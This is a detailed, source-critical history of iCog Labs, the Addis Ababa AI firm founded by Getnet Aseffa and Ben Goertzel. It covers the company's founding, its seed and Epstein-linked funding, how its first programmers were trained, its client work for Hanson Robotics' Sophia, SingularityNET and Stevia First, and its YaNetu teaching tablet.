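# iCog Labs: how an artificial intelligence company was founded in Addis Ababa, and what became of it

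## How did Getnet Aseffa and Ben Goertzel come to found an AI lab in Addis Ababa?

iCog Labs is an artificial intelligence company that began in Addis Ababa, the capital of Ethiopia. Its founders are Getnet Aseffa, an Ethiopian computer scientist, and Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher. They first met in person in September 2012 and had a lab at work by the following year. Their plan was to sell programming to clients abroad and spend the income on research towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to learn and reason across the full range of tasks that people can. On its website, under the heading *Building Beneficial AGI for humanity*, the company still gives AGI as its aim, and it now lists Dubai alongside Addis Ababa as a location.

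AGI is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which does one job, such as recognising objects in pictures. In 2012 few scientists thought AGI worth pursuing, but Goertzel had pursued it since the 1980s. In *Goertzel vs Epstein*, a statement about research money he accepted from the financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, he recalls AGI as an "obscure little corner of science" for which he could hardly raise funds. That helps explain his interest in Addis Ababa, which had many inexpensive programmers.

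Goertzel's main project was OpenCog, which he co-founded. This open-source software combines several AI methods around a shared store of knowledge, the Atomspace. The Atomspace holds pieces of knowledge, each with a confidence level and a measure of how much attention it should get, so that different programs can combine them. One such program, MOSES, works by a kind of artificial evolution. It generates small candidate programs, keeps those that best fit the data, varies them and tries again. In a profile from about 2018, Ethiojobs' *About iCog*, the company called the Atomspace and MOSES the best parts of OpenCog that Goertzel's team had built so far. iCog now works on a redesign, OpenCog Hyperon.

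The founders also both believed in the Singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and technological change becomes extremely fast. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, popularised the idea and expects the Singularity by 2045. Kurzweil's readership brought the two men together.

### From a repair shop to a Skype lecture

Getnet (Ethiopians go by their given names) learned about machines by fixing cars, radios and computers in a mechanical and electrical workshop, and he also wrote simple software for small businesses, as he told the journalist Thomas Lewton for Almost Emerging's *These Tools Not Only Have The Power To Disrupt*. Most public universities had no computers, so he served two years in the military to get into the Defence Engineering College. There he had internet access around the clock and could take apart old computers and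 even open up aircraft.

A friend then recommended "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal", an article on Kurzweil's ideas that Time magazine ran in February 2011, according to We Are Tech Africa's *Getnet Aseffa, the Ethiopian transhumanist betting on AI for development*. Getnet went on to read Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, three times in one week, he says. He graduated in computer science in 2012, according to Karas-Delcourt's *The Ethiopian AI Geeks Building Cutting-Edge Robots*, an English translation of a French press report from 2015. So he was a student or a recent graduate during the events that led to the company.

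In 2011 he wrote to Amara Angelica, the editor of KurzweilAI, Kurzweil's website for news of advanced technology. They began to correspond regularly, and she sent him material for seminars he was running in Addis Ababa on AGI, the Singularity, nanotechnology and self-driving cars. According to Goertzel's *Four Days at the Frontiers of Ethiopian Futurism* (2012), these took place every one to three months and drew about 700 people each. Goertzel had not attended any, so the number presumably came from Getnet. Karas-Delcourt gives a less precise figure, several hundred, for the seminars of the next three years.

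Angelica knew Goertzel from futurist conferences and through his ties to Kurzweil, and she introduced the two men by email. Goertzel dates the introduction to February 2012 in *AI and Ethiopia* (2012), which he wrote for KurzweilAI that October. Later in the article he says he connected with Getnet "last year", which would mean 2011, but he may have been thinking of the year Getnet first wrote to Angelica. In the company's account, Tsegaye's *A Look Back at the First AGI Seminar in Ethiopia*, the founders met by accident during a Skype call with Angelica. Goertzel's February date deserves more trust, since he wrote it down within eight months and the company's version came more than two years later.

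After they exchanged some emails, Getnet arranged for Goertzel to lecture by Skype on AGI and the Singularity at the Addis Ababa Institute of Technology, the engineering school of Addis Ababa University. The audience asked about everything from practical uses of AI to the risks of superhuman machines. Goertzel was impressed enough by the questions to accept an invitation from Getnet, who wanted help planning what he described as Ethiopia's first AI research laboratory.

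### Four days in September 2012

Ethiopia was a convenient stop for Goertzel, who was dividing his year between Hong Kong and Washington, because Addis Ababa lies roughly halfway between them. He arrived on a Sunday and left that Wednesday. He spent his days following Getnet from meeting to meeting and his nights on a laptop, with the slowest internet connection he had used in years.

On the Monday, Goertzel toured the university's robotics and optics laboratories. The equipment was plain but worked, and the optics students were running experiments with improvised apparatus. He also met a Turkish doctoral student in AI who did consulting work in the city. Much of the data her customers wanted to analyse existed only in handwritten Amharic, and she knew of no software that could turn it into digital text. At the institute, Goertzel learned that students had written several master's theses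 on this problem, but nobody had tested their code thoroughly or turned it into a product. Elsewhere in the city, too, he found capable people working on related projects without knowing of one another.

His own seminar, on the Tuesday, lasted two and a half hours and covered the Singularity, AGI, machine learning and its use against disease and ageing, and what AI might do for Ethiopia. Getnet had limited the audience to 50 to 70 people to encourage discussion. They included lecturers, graduate students, university administrators and some senior government officials. The part about Ethiopia interested them most. Nearly everyone accepted that AI could help with the country's problems, and they kept bringing up mobile phones, which had reached farmers who barely had enough to eat.

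Listeners were less receptive to human-level AI and an end to ageing. Goertzel attributed this to religion, saying that in a devout country many of them felt such things went against a God-given order, though a minority of the scientists and engineers embraced them. Tsegaye's article on the first AGI seminar, which seems to describe the same event, also reports that most questions concerned industry and services. Later, the objection Getnet kept hearing was about priorities. His relatives asked why anyone would build futuristic technology in a country with so much poverty, and he told Lewton that most people did not think a company like iCog Labs should exist in Ethiopia.

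On the last day the two men met the institute's director, a South Korean who had left Samsung and had been in the job for two months. They discussed setting up an AI laboratory at the institute. People liked the idea, but the computer engineering department had nobody who could teach the AI and machine learning courses listed in its catalogue. The university was willing to let foreign professors teach by video link.

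Goertzel also asked about pay. In the KurzweilAI article, he wrote that a competent programmer in Addis Ababa who knew C++ and Java and had a grounding in algorithms earned around $100 a month, and an experienced expert perhaps double that. A flat of reasonable quality rented for $90 a month.

### What each side had to offer

Out of these four days Goertzel built an argument that ran in two directions. AI could help Ethiopia, and Ethiopia could help AI.

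He based the first half on leapfrogging, which means adopting a new technology without passing through the older ones, as African villages did when they got mobile phones without ever having landlines. Ethiopia might do the same with AI. He had already used OpenCog to predict failures in power transformers, which might help with Ethiopia's fast-growing and unreliable grid. A dialogue system that people could reach by mobile phone might give medical advice. Drones with better machine vision could survey crops and track the spread of plant disease. He wrote that Ethiopians already had the skills to do nearly all of this and that the government had the money and the motivation, but that the country lacked an organisation to do it.

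The argument for developing AI in Ethiopia was about cost. Nanotechnology, robotics and biotechnology need expensive equipment, which is hard to maintain when spare parts are far away. One of Getnet's friends, who built robots at home, complained that a $5 component could cost $100 to ship. Goertzel argued that AI needed only computers, clever programmers and an internet connection, and that Ethiopia could supply them at prices that India, China and Eastern Europe would struggle to match. OpenCog's developers already worked on several continents, so a team in Addis Ababa could join them. Goertzel thought the breakthrough from narrow AI to AGI could come from a developing country.

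He put the financial side more bluntly in an August 2014 email to Epstein's foundation, which wanted to publish an article about the lab. Finishing OpenCog might take hundreds of person-years, he wrote, and cheap labour made it easier to imagine funding that through private investors or consulting income. At the wages he had quoted in 2012, a hundred person-years would come to between $120,000 and $240,000 in pay, a very small sum for an attempt at human-level AI, though it leaves out training, equipment and bandwidth.

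Goertzel based his judgments of wages, the programmers' competence, the quality of teaching and the government's willingness to pay on impressions from one four-day visit. He left the capital once and mostly met people Getnet knew. He acknowledged that four days was "barely enough time to form an initial impression". His claim that AI needs little besides programmers and computers was a general view of the field that he held before the visit.

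Some of the impressions did not last. The 2012 article says that the necessary expertise was in place "right now". In the 2014 email, Goertzel recalls that none of the young programmers he met knew much about AI. They also had little experience of modern development methods or shared code sites such as GitHub, so any AI project would first need a lot of training. The two statements are hard to reconcile, but the later one is more believable because he had worked with the people concerned by then.

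His figures on schooling also look too high. He wrote that 60 to 70 per cent of Ethiopians finished high school. *Artificial Intelligence Catches Fire in Ethiopia*, an August 2015 article in the magazine Techonomy that iCog Labs reposted, reported that only 34 per cent of children reached the equivalent of ninth grade.

He was probably also too relaxed about infrastructure. A decent internet connection cost hundreds of dollars a month, which he called a relatively modest price, although it was at least as much as two programmers earned at the lower wage. He expected rapid improvement, but in *Ethiopia aims to become Africa's artificial intelligence (AI) giant* (2018), Getnet told Africanews that the company had been paying $1,000 or $2,000 for a connection too slow to show video, and that better service had only just arrived. The early developers lost hundreds of lines of code to power cuts,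 according to Karas-Delcourt. By 2015 they were backing up their work almost every minute, and the company kept its servers in Germany.

The argument about wages still holds, because they were low by any standard. But a low salary was a poor guide to what a trained, connected and productive AI programmer would cost.

### From an idea to a company

Getnet already wanted to start a laboratory before Goertzel visited. In their conversations during the visit, they came up with the idea of a firm that would do AI programming for foreign clients. Ordinary outsourcing would have been simpler, since low prices alone would have attracted customers and the staff would have needed less training. But Goertzel wrote in the 2014 email that this would not have satisfied Getnet, whose aim was "to bring the Singularity to Ethiopia". iCog Labs has since listed promoting the "coming age of Technological Singularity"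 in Ethiopia and Africa as part of its mission. The founders were able to begin once an American investor had offered seed money for training.

Sources disagree on whether they founded the company in 2012 or 2013. Techonomy gives 2012. So does *Artificial Intelligence Ignites in Ethiopia*, but that is a near-identical draft of the Techonomy article, found among the Epstein papers that the US Justice Department released, so it is not independent evidence. Karas-Delcourt's report of November 2015 describes the company as three years old, which also points to late 2012. The company gives 2013 on its current website and in the Ethiojobs profile, as does Lewton.

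The dates probably differ because people are dating different events. Tsegay, apparently the same company writer as Tsegaye, writes in *AIs, Ethiopian Food and iCog Labs* that the seminars with the institute started in 2012 and that the company had been developing AI since 2013. If so, the founders met and agreed on the idea in 2012 and opened for work the next year. A registration date would settle the question, but neither the company's own histories nor the press reports give one. 2013 is the better date for the company's founding, and 2012 for the start of the partnership.

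iCog Labs was first called Addis AI Lab. Tseagye used that name in *Artificial Intelligence In Addis*, an article for the November 2013 issue of the city magazine Zoma, which placed the lab near Sidist Kilo, in the university district, and listed five research projects and one small commercial one. When iCog Labs reposted the article, its editors added that Addis AI Lab was the company's former name. The new name was in use by July 2014, when the company called itself iCog-Labs in *Open Cog Signed an Agreement with Addis Ababa University (AAU)*. On 23 July Epstein's foundation was still asking Goertzel about the "Addis AI Lab", and four days later he replied that it was now called iCog Labs. The name therefore changed within about eight months of the Zoma article.

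Undark's *In Artificial Intelligence, Young Ethiopians Eye a Fertile Future* calls iCog Labs Ethiopia's first AI lab. In its Ethiojobs profile, the company claimed to be the first private AI and robotics research company in East Africa. Tseagye wrote more cautiously in 2013 that it was "said to be" the pioneer in sub-Saharan Africa. The claim to be first in Ethiopia is plausible for a private firm devoted to AI research, and no other company claims the title in the press reports. The claim is weaker for AI work in general, because students at the institute had been writing theses on machine reading of Amharic before Goertzel arrived, and by 2015 another Ethiopian company, EthioCloud, had built software that did it.

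## Who paid for the lab, and how were its first programmers trained?

Goertzel knew software entrepreneurs in the West and was confident he could find clients among them for a cheap programming firm in Addis Ababa. But in the August 2014 email to Epstein's foundation, he said the firm could not sell its programmers' work until they had trained in AI and agile development (building software in short cycles with frequent testing and revision), and somebody had to pay them while they trained.

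### The seed money

Sander Olson, a technology investor from Maryland who also wrote for the futurist blog Next Big Future, offered to pay to train a first team. Goertzel had told him about Getnet and his circle of programmers and Singularity enthusiasts during a visit to Washington. Olson saw the value of cheap AI outsourcing and liked the idea of being the first to bring AI software development to a country of 90 million people.

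In his email, Goertzel spells the name both Olson and Olsen, and he doesn't give the amount or terms of the investment. Olson seems to have stayed involved after investing. iCog Labs' *About us* lists him as Sander Olsen, strategic advisor, in a leadership team with Getnet as chief executive, Goertzel as chief scientific advisor and David Hart as chief information officer.

Undark reported in 2018 that iCog Labs had launched in 2013 with $50,000 and four programmers, but did not say where the money came from. Olson is the only early investor Goertzel mentions, so he probably provided most or all of it, though the founders may have contributed some.

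At local wages, $50,000 was a lot of money. Four people at $150 a month, the middle of the range Goertzel had quoted in 2012, would have cost $7,200 a year, so the money would have covered their salaries for nearly seven years. But the internet connection may have cost more than the staff. Getnet recalled two monthly prices for it, $1,000 and $2,000. Salaries and bandwidth together would have used up the money in about two and a half years at the lower price and about nineteen months at the higher. The lab also had to pay rent and buy computers, on which Ethiopia charged high import duties.

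By August 2014, less than two years after the lab opened, Goertzel said it was supporting itself with consulting revenue, though he gave no figures.

The Ethiopian government seems to have contributed little, despite Goertzel's hopes in 2012. By 2018 it was encouraging investment in manufacturing, and Getnet told Undark that officials considered advanced technology a luxury. iCog Labs lists the US Embassy and Japan's aid agency, JICA, among its partners but does not say whether either gave it money.

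### Teachers in Hong Kong

Even the Addis Ababa Institute of Technology was short of AI teachers, so iCog could hardly expect to hire any locally. Instead, each recruit learned by working with a partner from the OpenCog team, usually someone in Hong Kong, where Goertzel led a group at Hong Kong Polytechnic University. The recruits also relied heavily on Coursera, a website that offers university courses. Once the first group had learned enough, they trained later hires, who Goertzel says had an easier time.

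The first programmers learned AI by working with a partner abroad, and they presumably also had to learn the work habits that foreign clients would expect.

Goertzel wrote that the team could have expanded much faster, but that he and Getnet wanted every new programmer to have a solid grounding in AI and agile development first. He did not say how long this training took or whether anyone failed to reach the standard.

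Goertzel also saw training Ethiopians as partly an end in itself. Google, Facebook, Baidu and Microsoft were hiring more and more of the leading AI academics, and he wanted OpenCog to become an alternative to these companies' work, a "Linux of AGI". Volunteers, academics and companies around the world have together built Linux, an operating system that has taken more than 70,000 person-years of work by one estimate. Goertzel hoped that Ethiopians who learned on OpenCog would keep contributing to it and would also be able to judge what AI could do for their own country.

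Some of the teachers came to Addis Ababa in January 2014. Goertzel brought Ruiting and Scott from the Hong Kong team, a colleague from Seattle called Cosmo, and an Israeli documentary maker, Roy Cohen. According to Tsegaye, in *OpenCog In Ethiopia*, they were the lab's first visitors from abroad. They spent two days working with the staff in the office and explaining how to write programs for natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Tsegaye found the atmosphere electric but claimed a caveman's knowledge of computers, so the account is less reliable on how much anyone learned.

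On the third day the visitors went to the Institute of Technology. iCog had planned a large seminar there, but the institute said it was not ready, so the visitors instead met senior officials and heads of department, who promised to launch a master's degree in AI. Goertzel had drafted a curriculum for the degree on iCog's behalf about six months earlier. Those at the meeting discussed having him and some of his colleagues teach courses online, through a platform that iCog would build. The degree would have helped iCog because the university would have taken over some of the training the company was paying for.

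It is unclear whether the lab ever got staff this way. The 2015 Techonomy article, which the magazine Worth also carries, reported that iCog had worked with the institute to form the country's first postgraduate AI programme, but gave no starting date or number of students. The draft, *Artificial Intelligence Ignites in Ethiopia*, had described the programme as "post-doctorate", which does not fit a master's degree.

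Tsegay gives a similar account of a later trip by Goertzel and other associates. They joined the staff in the office the morning after they arrived, and on 4 February they visited the Ministry of Science and Technology. iCog had organised three international technology seminars with the institute since 2012, and they came partly to hold a fourth.

In early 2014, two of iCog's first programmers moved from Addis Ababa to Hong Kong to join the OpenCog team there. Goertzel wanted the move to bring the two groups closer together. Because iCog had started with four programmers, it also lost a good part of its most experienced staff, at least for a time.

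The Hong Kong team was expanding at the time. In November 2013, Goertzel told Epstein in *Publicity, funding, book published, AGI, etc* (Goertzel 2013) that he had won a second Hong Kong government grant, for natural language dialogue work, and would have ten programmers there the following year. He does not say whether the two Ethiopians were among them, but the dates are consistent with that.

The Hong Kong government put up 90 per cent of the money for these grants if private donors supplied the other 10 per cent. In the South China Morning Post article *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million in Hong Kong*, Mycroft traced at least HK$8.9 million (about $1.14 million) in such grants. Goertzel does not mention iCog being charged for the Hong Kong developers' time. If it wasn't, Hong Kong's taxpayers paid for part of the first Ethiopian team's training, and that training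 cost more than the $50,000.

### Where the recruits came from

Goertzel considered recruitment the easy part. He wrote that Ethiopia had more bright young graduates in computer science and engineering than interesting jobs for them, and that Getnet's problems were training and infrastructure. Getnet already knew many of the likely candidates through his seminars, and some of the first hires were probably among them.

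iCog had little competition for people who wanted to work on AI. Most African software companies did routine work such as building websites and running databases. Goertzel estimated that Addis Ababa had one or two dozen small outsourcing firms, while Worth's article cites the Ministry of Trade and Industry for 95 software businesses with customers worldwide. They may have been counting different things. Goertzel believed that iCog was the only firm in the country to concentrate on AI, robotics and bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer. IBM had put Watson supercomputers in Nairobi, Lagos and Cape Town, but none of the big technology companies had yet moved into Ethiopia.

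Addis Ababa University was the obvious source of students, and it had signed an agreement with OpenCog by July 2014. Accounts of this relationship contain much more detail about meetings and curricula than about how many students iCog hired.

Student interns did contribute. One of them built Amharic text-to-speech tools at the lab in the summer of 2014. Goertzel calls them the first, which may mean the first anywhere or only the first at iCog. The narrower reading is safer, because the draft of the Worth article credits another company, EthioCloud, with the first. Around the same time, an iCog developer began adapting OpenCog's language tools from English to Amharic. Local students had an advantage in this work because few of the mentors abroad could have known the language. By 2018 interns were also working on hardware, and Undark published a photograph of one repairing the camera of Abebe,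 a football-playing robot.

The connection with Mekelle University, in the far north, looks more like public teaching than recruitment. Undark's reporters met students there taking part in Solve IT, a national coding programme that iCog had launched that year. Yonathan Amaniel, aged 20, and his classmates had built an early prototype of a self-driving tractor. One of them, Bisrat Seyoum, came from a family of subsistence farmers, and his father had told him how hard it was to plough with oxen. Their trainer, Eman Asfaw, was herself a 22-year-old software engineering student, so here too people were teaching a subject they had only recently learned. Undark does not report that any of the Mekelle students later worked for the company.

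The founders also considered bringing university researchers into the lab itself. In 2014 they were discussing a second site in Hawassa, a smaller city a few hours' drive from the capital, with lower costs and cleaner air. Goertzel imagined software engineers working there with graduate students, academics and foreign visitors, in a sort of Ethiopian version of the MIT Media Lab, the American centre for research on new technology. The draft article described this branch as coming soon, but the published version left it out and reported instead that iCog had doubled its office space.

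### Did Jeffrey Epstein fund the lab?

Epstein did not pay for the launch, but he probably gave the lab $25,000 later. His publicists often overstated his support. In the November 2013 email, Goertzel told Epstein that people kept congratulating him on money he had not received. In August 2014, Goertzel wrote that the foundation "hasn't actually funded iCog Labs" or the OpenCog researchers there. Its money had gone towards the private share of the Hong Kong grants. According to Yeni Safak's *Epstein funded Hong Kong AI research through disgraced financier's grants*, it passed through Humanity+, a futurist non-profit, to Goertzel's company Novamente. Goertzel added that support for iCog would be "awesome", and that he did not mind a press release linking the foundation with the lab.

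Epstein seems to have donated afterwards. In his 2026 statement, Goertzel lists $25,000 for "the AI Lab in Ethiopia" under 2014, separately from $45,000 for Hong Kong. He says Epstein was interested largely because he wanted to publicise his funding of AI in Africa. If both accounts are right, Epstein paid after 15 August 2014.

The year is uncertain, because Goertzel reconstructed the list mostly from the released emails and warns of small errors. Mycroft found that he asked Epstein for $25,000 in 2015, and Vashon Beachcomber's *Islander bankrolled by Epstein on and off for nearly two decades* (2026) reports that Epstein approved that amount the same day. Neither source gives the purpose of the money. Goertzel's list has no $25,000 item for 2015, so this could be the Ethiopian donation, listed under the wrong year. Scientific American's *Epstein files show a complicated relationship with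 science and journalism* also refers to a lab in Ethiopia that Epstein "had helped to fund", but gives no amount or date.

A $25,000 gift would have been substantial, equal to half the lab's reported starting capital. Epstein had already helped iCog indirectly, since his Hong Kong donations supported the team that trained its programmers.

### Who wrote the Worth article?

Epstein's wish for publicity probably also led to the 2015 article. Worth's author page *Christina Galbraith* credits it to Galbraith, a New York science writer who had recently been head of media and content at Enhanced Education, one of Epstein's foundations. Neither the author page nor the article mentions Epstein. In 2014, the foundation emailed Goertzel about a feature on the lab. The Justice Department removed the sender's name from those emails, but Galbraith probably wrote them, given her job and the draft among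 Epstein's papers.

Parts of the draft, including the Hawassa plan and the description of Hanson Robotics, closely follow what Goertzel sent the foundation in August 2014. The published version adds the number of engineers, 25, which most likely came from the founders and so should count as the company's own figure. It omits the draft's description of iCog as self-supporting, which Goertzel had also used.

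## How did it earn money while doing AI research?

iCog Labs earned its money from programming contracts, mostly with companies abroad, and its staff spent part of their time on OpenCog. Goertzel told Epstein's foundation in August 2014 that the contracts might also lead to exciting developments of their own.

The two kinds of work overlapped, because the staff used OpenCog's tools on clients' projects. In its Ethiojobs profile, the company said it used OpenCog in almost every project, and that its programmers fixed bugs and added features. Its website says it uses OpenCog "as appropriate". The website's claim is easier to believe, because some contracts, such as one for automating accounts, did not obviously need OpenCog. Where a project did need it, the client was in effect paying iCog to test and improve a research tool. It is unclear how many hours the staff spent on research that no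 client had asked for.

In August 2014 that research covered computational linguistics, computer vision and data visualisation. For clients, iCog was working on robots, the genetics of long life, accounting, educational games and websites that people could use in ordinary language. Goertzel listed customers in Hong Kong, the United States, Taiwan and Australia, but none in Ethiopia. Hruy Tsegaye, an early employee who also wrote for the company's website, later explained why there was so little business at home. In *The Business of Emerging Technologies in Ethiopia*, presented at a United Nations trade meeting in Geneva, Tsegaye (2018) described the local technology market as tiny and said that most of the financial rules dated from the 1960s and made technology businesses chaotic to run.

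### Clients from Goertzel's circle

Goertzel had expected to find clients among the software entrepreneurs he knew. Several of iCog's most important clients and partners were organisations he helped to run. According to TWIML's *Ben Goertzel*, he was chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, a Hong Kong maker of humanoid robots, and led the software team behind its robot Sophia. He also leads the OpenCog Foundation and SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI services that iCog helped to build. His company Novamente was another partner.

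Other clients with no obvious connection to Goertzel included Hershey, the American chocolate maker; BuildDirect, a Canadian online shop; and Polo Grounds Music, a Sony Music label that wanted software to recommend songs. In 2018, Undark also listed Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, as a client. Goertzel may have introduced some of these clients too, but there is no direct evidence that he did.

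Goertzel's contacts were very useful to a new firm in Addis Ababa. Foreign companies had little reason to trust an unknown supplier with a slow internet connection, but Goertzel could vouch for iCog's programmers to Hanson Robotics. Hanson Robotics also used OpenCog in its robots, so iCog's staff could work for a paying client on software they already knew.

The drawback was that iCog's clients were less independent of one another than they appeared. If Goertzel fell out with a partner, or his ventures ran short of money at the same time, iCog could lose several sources of income at once. He also had an interest on both sides of some contracts, as co-founder of iCog and a senior figure at the client. That could have helped iCog win work, but also made it harder for Getnet to insist on a higher price.

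### Genes for a sweetener company

One of the more unusual contracts came from Stevia First, a Californian company developing ways to produce stevia, a calorie-free plant-based sweetener. (iCog's profile wrongly puts Stevia First's headquarters in Canada.) In May 2014, Stevia First (2014) announced that it would use machine learning to improve production and then build an AI platform for the life sciences. In November, Stevia First (2014) said it was also applying this "AI Scientist" programme to drink recipes, which must balance cost, taste, safety and other factors.

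The announcements credit the company's own staff and "a network of consultants", without naming iCog. iCog's own profile and the 2015 article in Worth describe its part. According to Worth, iCog was mapping the genetics of longevity for Stevia First and another Californian company, Age Reversal Incorporated. The draft, *Artificial Intelligence Ignites in Ethiopia*, adds that iCog was helping Stevia First optimise production of the sweetener.

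The connection between sweeteners and ageing was diabetes. Stevia First wanted to find geroprotectors, substances that slow ageing and might also prevent or reverse obesity and type 2 diabetes. It first needed to know which genes mattered. In March, Stevia First (2015) said the programme was analysing publicly available data on the genetics of ageing. iCog says its bioinformatics team used MOSES, the OpenCog tool that evolves small programs, for its analysis.

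*Advanced AI*, a set of slides from the Epstein papers, shows how MOSES can be used on this kind of problem. The slides include work by Mike Duncan and Goertzel, and one example compares supercentenarians, people who have reached 110, with healthy people of about 80. It is unclear whether iCog's staff took part in that research, but the method is the same.

The input is a table with a row for each person, showing which variants of certain genes they have and which group they belong to. MOSES writes short logical rules for predicting the group from the variants. For example, a rule might predict that someone belongs to the long-lived group if they have variant A and lack variant B. MOSES tries each rule on the whole table and keeps those that sort the most people correctly. It then changes them slightly, by adding a condition, removing one or swapping one variant for another, and tries again.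 After many rounds, it has a collection of rules that fit the data well.

Because the rules are short, a biologist can read them and see which genes they use. The rules can also capture combinations, such as a variant that makes a difference only when another is present. A method that examined one gene at a time could miss both variants.

According to NutraIngredients' *Stevia First says tie-in with biotech firm will help drive dietary ingredient* (2015), Stevia First planned to use the results to give BioViva, a company developing gene therapies, lists of new genes and gene combinations. It also planned to use the results to look for foods, supplements and drugs that act on the same genetic pathways.

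Lists like these are only a starting point. Genetic data usually has far more variants than people, especially when the people are as rare as supercentenarians, so some rules will fit by chance. Researchers therefore have to test the rules on people whose data MOSES has not seen. Even a rule that passes may use a gene that accompanies long life without causing it, and only laboratory work can settle that. The contract shows that iCog could sell this kind of analysis, but neither iCog nor Stevia First seems to have published the gene lists or any such test, so it is unclear whether the analysis found anything useful.

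iCog did get further use out of the method. It later worked on MOZI, a tool for a client in Hong Kong that lets biologists upload genetic data and have MOSES analyse it, so that they don't need to be AI specialists themselves. This was close to what the founders had intended, with one research tool serving several paying customers.

### Chocolate and customer service

For Hershey, iCog wrote software to predict trends from past data. In its company profile, iCog doesn't say what the program predicted, how accurate it was or whether Hershey used it, and argues that even a forecast that was more likely to be wrong than right would be too important to ignore. It also says that Hershey had acquired Nestlé, but Hershey only makes Nestlé's Kit Kat under licence. The profile is therefore better evidence that the contract existed than of how well it went.

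BuildDirect sells heavy home-improvement products, and its customers often need advice before they buy. In January 2017, iCog began developing a chatbot to answer their questions by phone or text. The chatbot was meant to learn from prepared text and records of earlier conversations between customers and staff, and to help people find products as a human agent would. iCog was still building the chatbot when it wrote the profile about a year later.

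Health was another line of business. Worth mentions automatic pill dispensers and elder-care robots, both for a Chinese company called Telehealth. The Ethiojobs profile lists Medelert 2.0, a "virtual health assistance" program.

### What did iCog contribute to Sophia?

iCog's best-known work was for Hanson Robotics. The two companies were working together by August 2014, before Sophia became famous, and iCog's programmers wrote software for several of Hanson's robots. In November 2015, in the French article that Karas-Delcourt later translated, the journalist Emeline Wuilbercq reported that they were improving image recognition, and mentioned Han, a robot that could recognise and imitate facial expressions.

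Much of this work was on perception. The robots had cameras in their eyes and necks, and iCog developed programs to follow moving objects and eyes, recognise objects and situations, identify who was speaking and guess a speaker's sex from their voice. Most of the code was open source, but Hanson kept some in a private repository that only authorised programmers in Hong Kong and at iCog could access. iCog also had an early prototype of Sophia in its office.

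Getnet claimed a larger role for iCog when Sophia visited Ethiopia. In Africanews' *Sophia the AI robot says Ethiopia is a special country* (2018), he says iCog built a "cognitive engine" for the robot, as well as its emotional activities and expressions. He doesn't explain what the engine did or how much of it was iCog's. Goertzel's team in Hong Kong was also working on Sophia's software, so iCog probably wrote only parts of these systems.

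iCog also programmed Sophia to speak Amharic, the robot's first language after English. This may have been a late addition, since in Undark's May 2018 article a trainer on an iCog programme was still describing Amharic on Sophia as one of the coolest things she could imagine.

The robot arrived at the end of June. A bag with some of its parts had disappeared at Frankfurt airport, and Sophia missed a dinner with the new prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, according to Africanews' *Sophia the robot misses dinner with Ethiopia PM after losing some parts* (2018). They met the following Monday. Sophia, in traditional Ethiopian dress, addressed Abiy in Amharic, and the Mail & Guardian reported that he laughed in disbelief. Almost Emerging quoted the robot as saying, "Your friends taught me a little Amharic." It is unclear whether Sophia could hold a conversation in the language or only deliver prepared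 sentences.

Hanson Robotics designed and made Sophia in Hong Kong, although the publicity could easily give the impression that it was Ethiopian. Associated Press' *Ethiopia's new prime minister meets with humanoid robot* accurately reported that Ethiopians had developed part of the software, and the French Treasury also credits iCog with helping to program the robot. That contribution was a considerable achievement for a company that had started with four programmers five years earlier.

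### SingularityNET

From 2017, iCog also helped build SingularityNET, Goertzel's online marketplace for AI services. A developer can put a program on the network and charge others to use it. Payments run on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers, so no single company has to control the accounts. Users originally paid in a digital currency called the AGI token.

Programs on the network can also buy services from each other. A program that summarises news, for instance, could pay another to translate foreign articles first. Goertzel and iCog hoped that enough of these exchanges would turn the network into a single, self-organising intelligence. iCog's profile contains no real argument for this. A market can combine specialised services without producing anything that has a general ability to learn and reason.

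In the profile, iCog says it was "in charge of" developing the system, but also that engineers in Russia, Hong Kong and other countries were working on it. iCog was therefore one of several teams, though evidently an important one.

SingularityNET suited iCog better than most of its clients because it also wanted to pursue AGI, whereas contracts like the chocolate forecast only funded iCog's AGI research. But working for SingularityNET also made iCog more dependent on Goertzel, who now led both the research project and one of iCog's main customers.

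### YaNetu, a product of its own

All of this work either belonged to others or was open to everyone. iCog's main attempt at a product of its own was YaNetu, a tablet with an animated teacher for children in places with few schools or teachers.

The idea came from an on-screen character made by Hanson Robotics. iCog's staff saw it and thought a similar character could teach, Tsegaye told Olson in *African Researcher Wants to Bring Teaching Tablet to Ethiopian Children*. By August 2014 there was a definite plan for the device and its software. Since few rural children had an internet connection, the tablet would work offline and download updates when it had a connection. Goertzel compared the project with One Laptop per Child, an American scheme to give cheap computers to children in poor countries, but said YaNetu would have AI tutors and a curriculum that local people had helped to develop.

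The tablet would have a colour touchscreen on one side, for games and conversations with "Miss YaNetu", and a black-and-white electronic-paper screen on the other, for textbooks. It would charge in sunlight and cost less than $40. That price was optimistic, since Amazon's cheapest tablet at the time cost $50 and had neither a second screen nor a solar panel.

iCog could not at first afford to put regular staff on the project, so student interns began it under the supervision of experienced programmers. By November 2015, according to Wuilbercq, ten programmers had been working on the software for a year at the company's expense. Some of the ten may have been interns. The app taught reading, writing and basic mathematics, and iCog wanted the teacher eventually to recognise children's emotions and answer their questions. It planned to use MOSES to adapt the lessons and OpenCog's language tools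 for conversation.

Then a competition, the Global Learning XPRIZE, offered $15 million for software that could teach children to read, write and do arithmetic without an adult. The organisers were supplying the tablets, so iCog put its own hardware aside and concentrated on the app.

In March 2016, iCog tried to raise $90,000 from the public. IEET's *Goertzel Launches Indiegogo to create AI Tablets for African Children* (2016) says the money would employ ten programmers, artists and curriculum designers full-time for a year. That is $750 a month each, several times what Goertzel had said programmers earned in 2012, although the sum may have included other costs. Tsegaye described a smaller team, with a couple of experienced programmers and some interns. He admitted that $90,000 was not enough for the whole project and said iCog had chosen an amount it could raise quickly. Olson, who interviewed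 him, was also iCog's seed investor, which the article does not mention. It is unclear how much the campaign raised.

YaNetu did not reach the XPRIZE final. The five finalists tested their software in Tanzanian villages for 15 months, and Kitkit School and onebillion shared the main prize in 2019 (Carnegie Mellon University, 2019). The winners had working software that thousands of children could use, while YaNetu had still needed money for basic development three years earlier.

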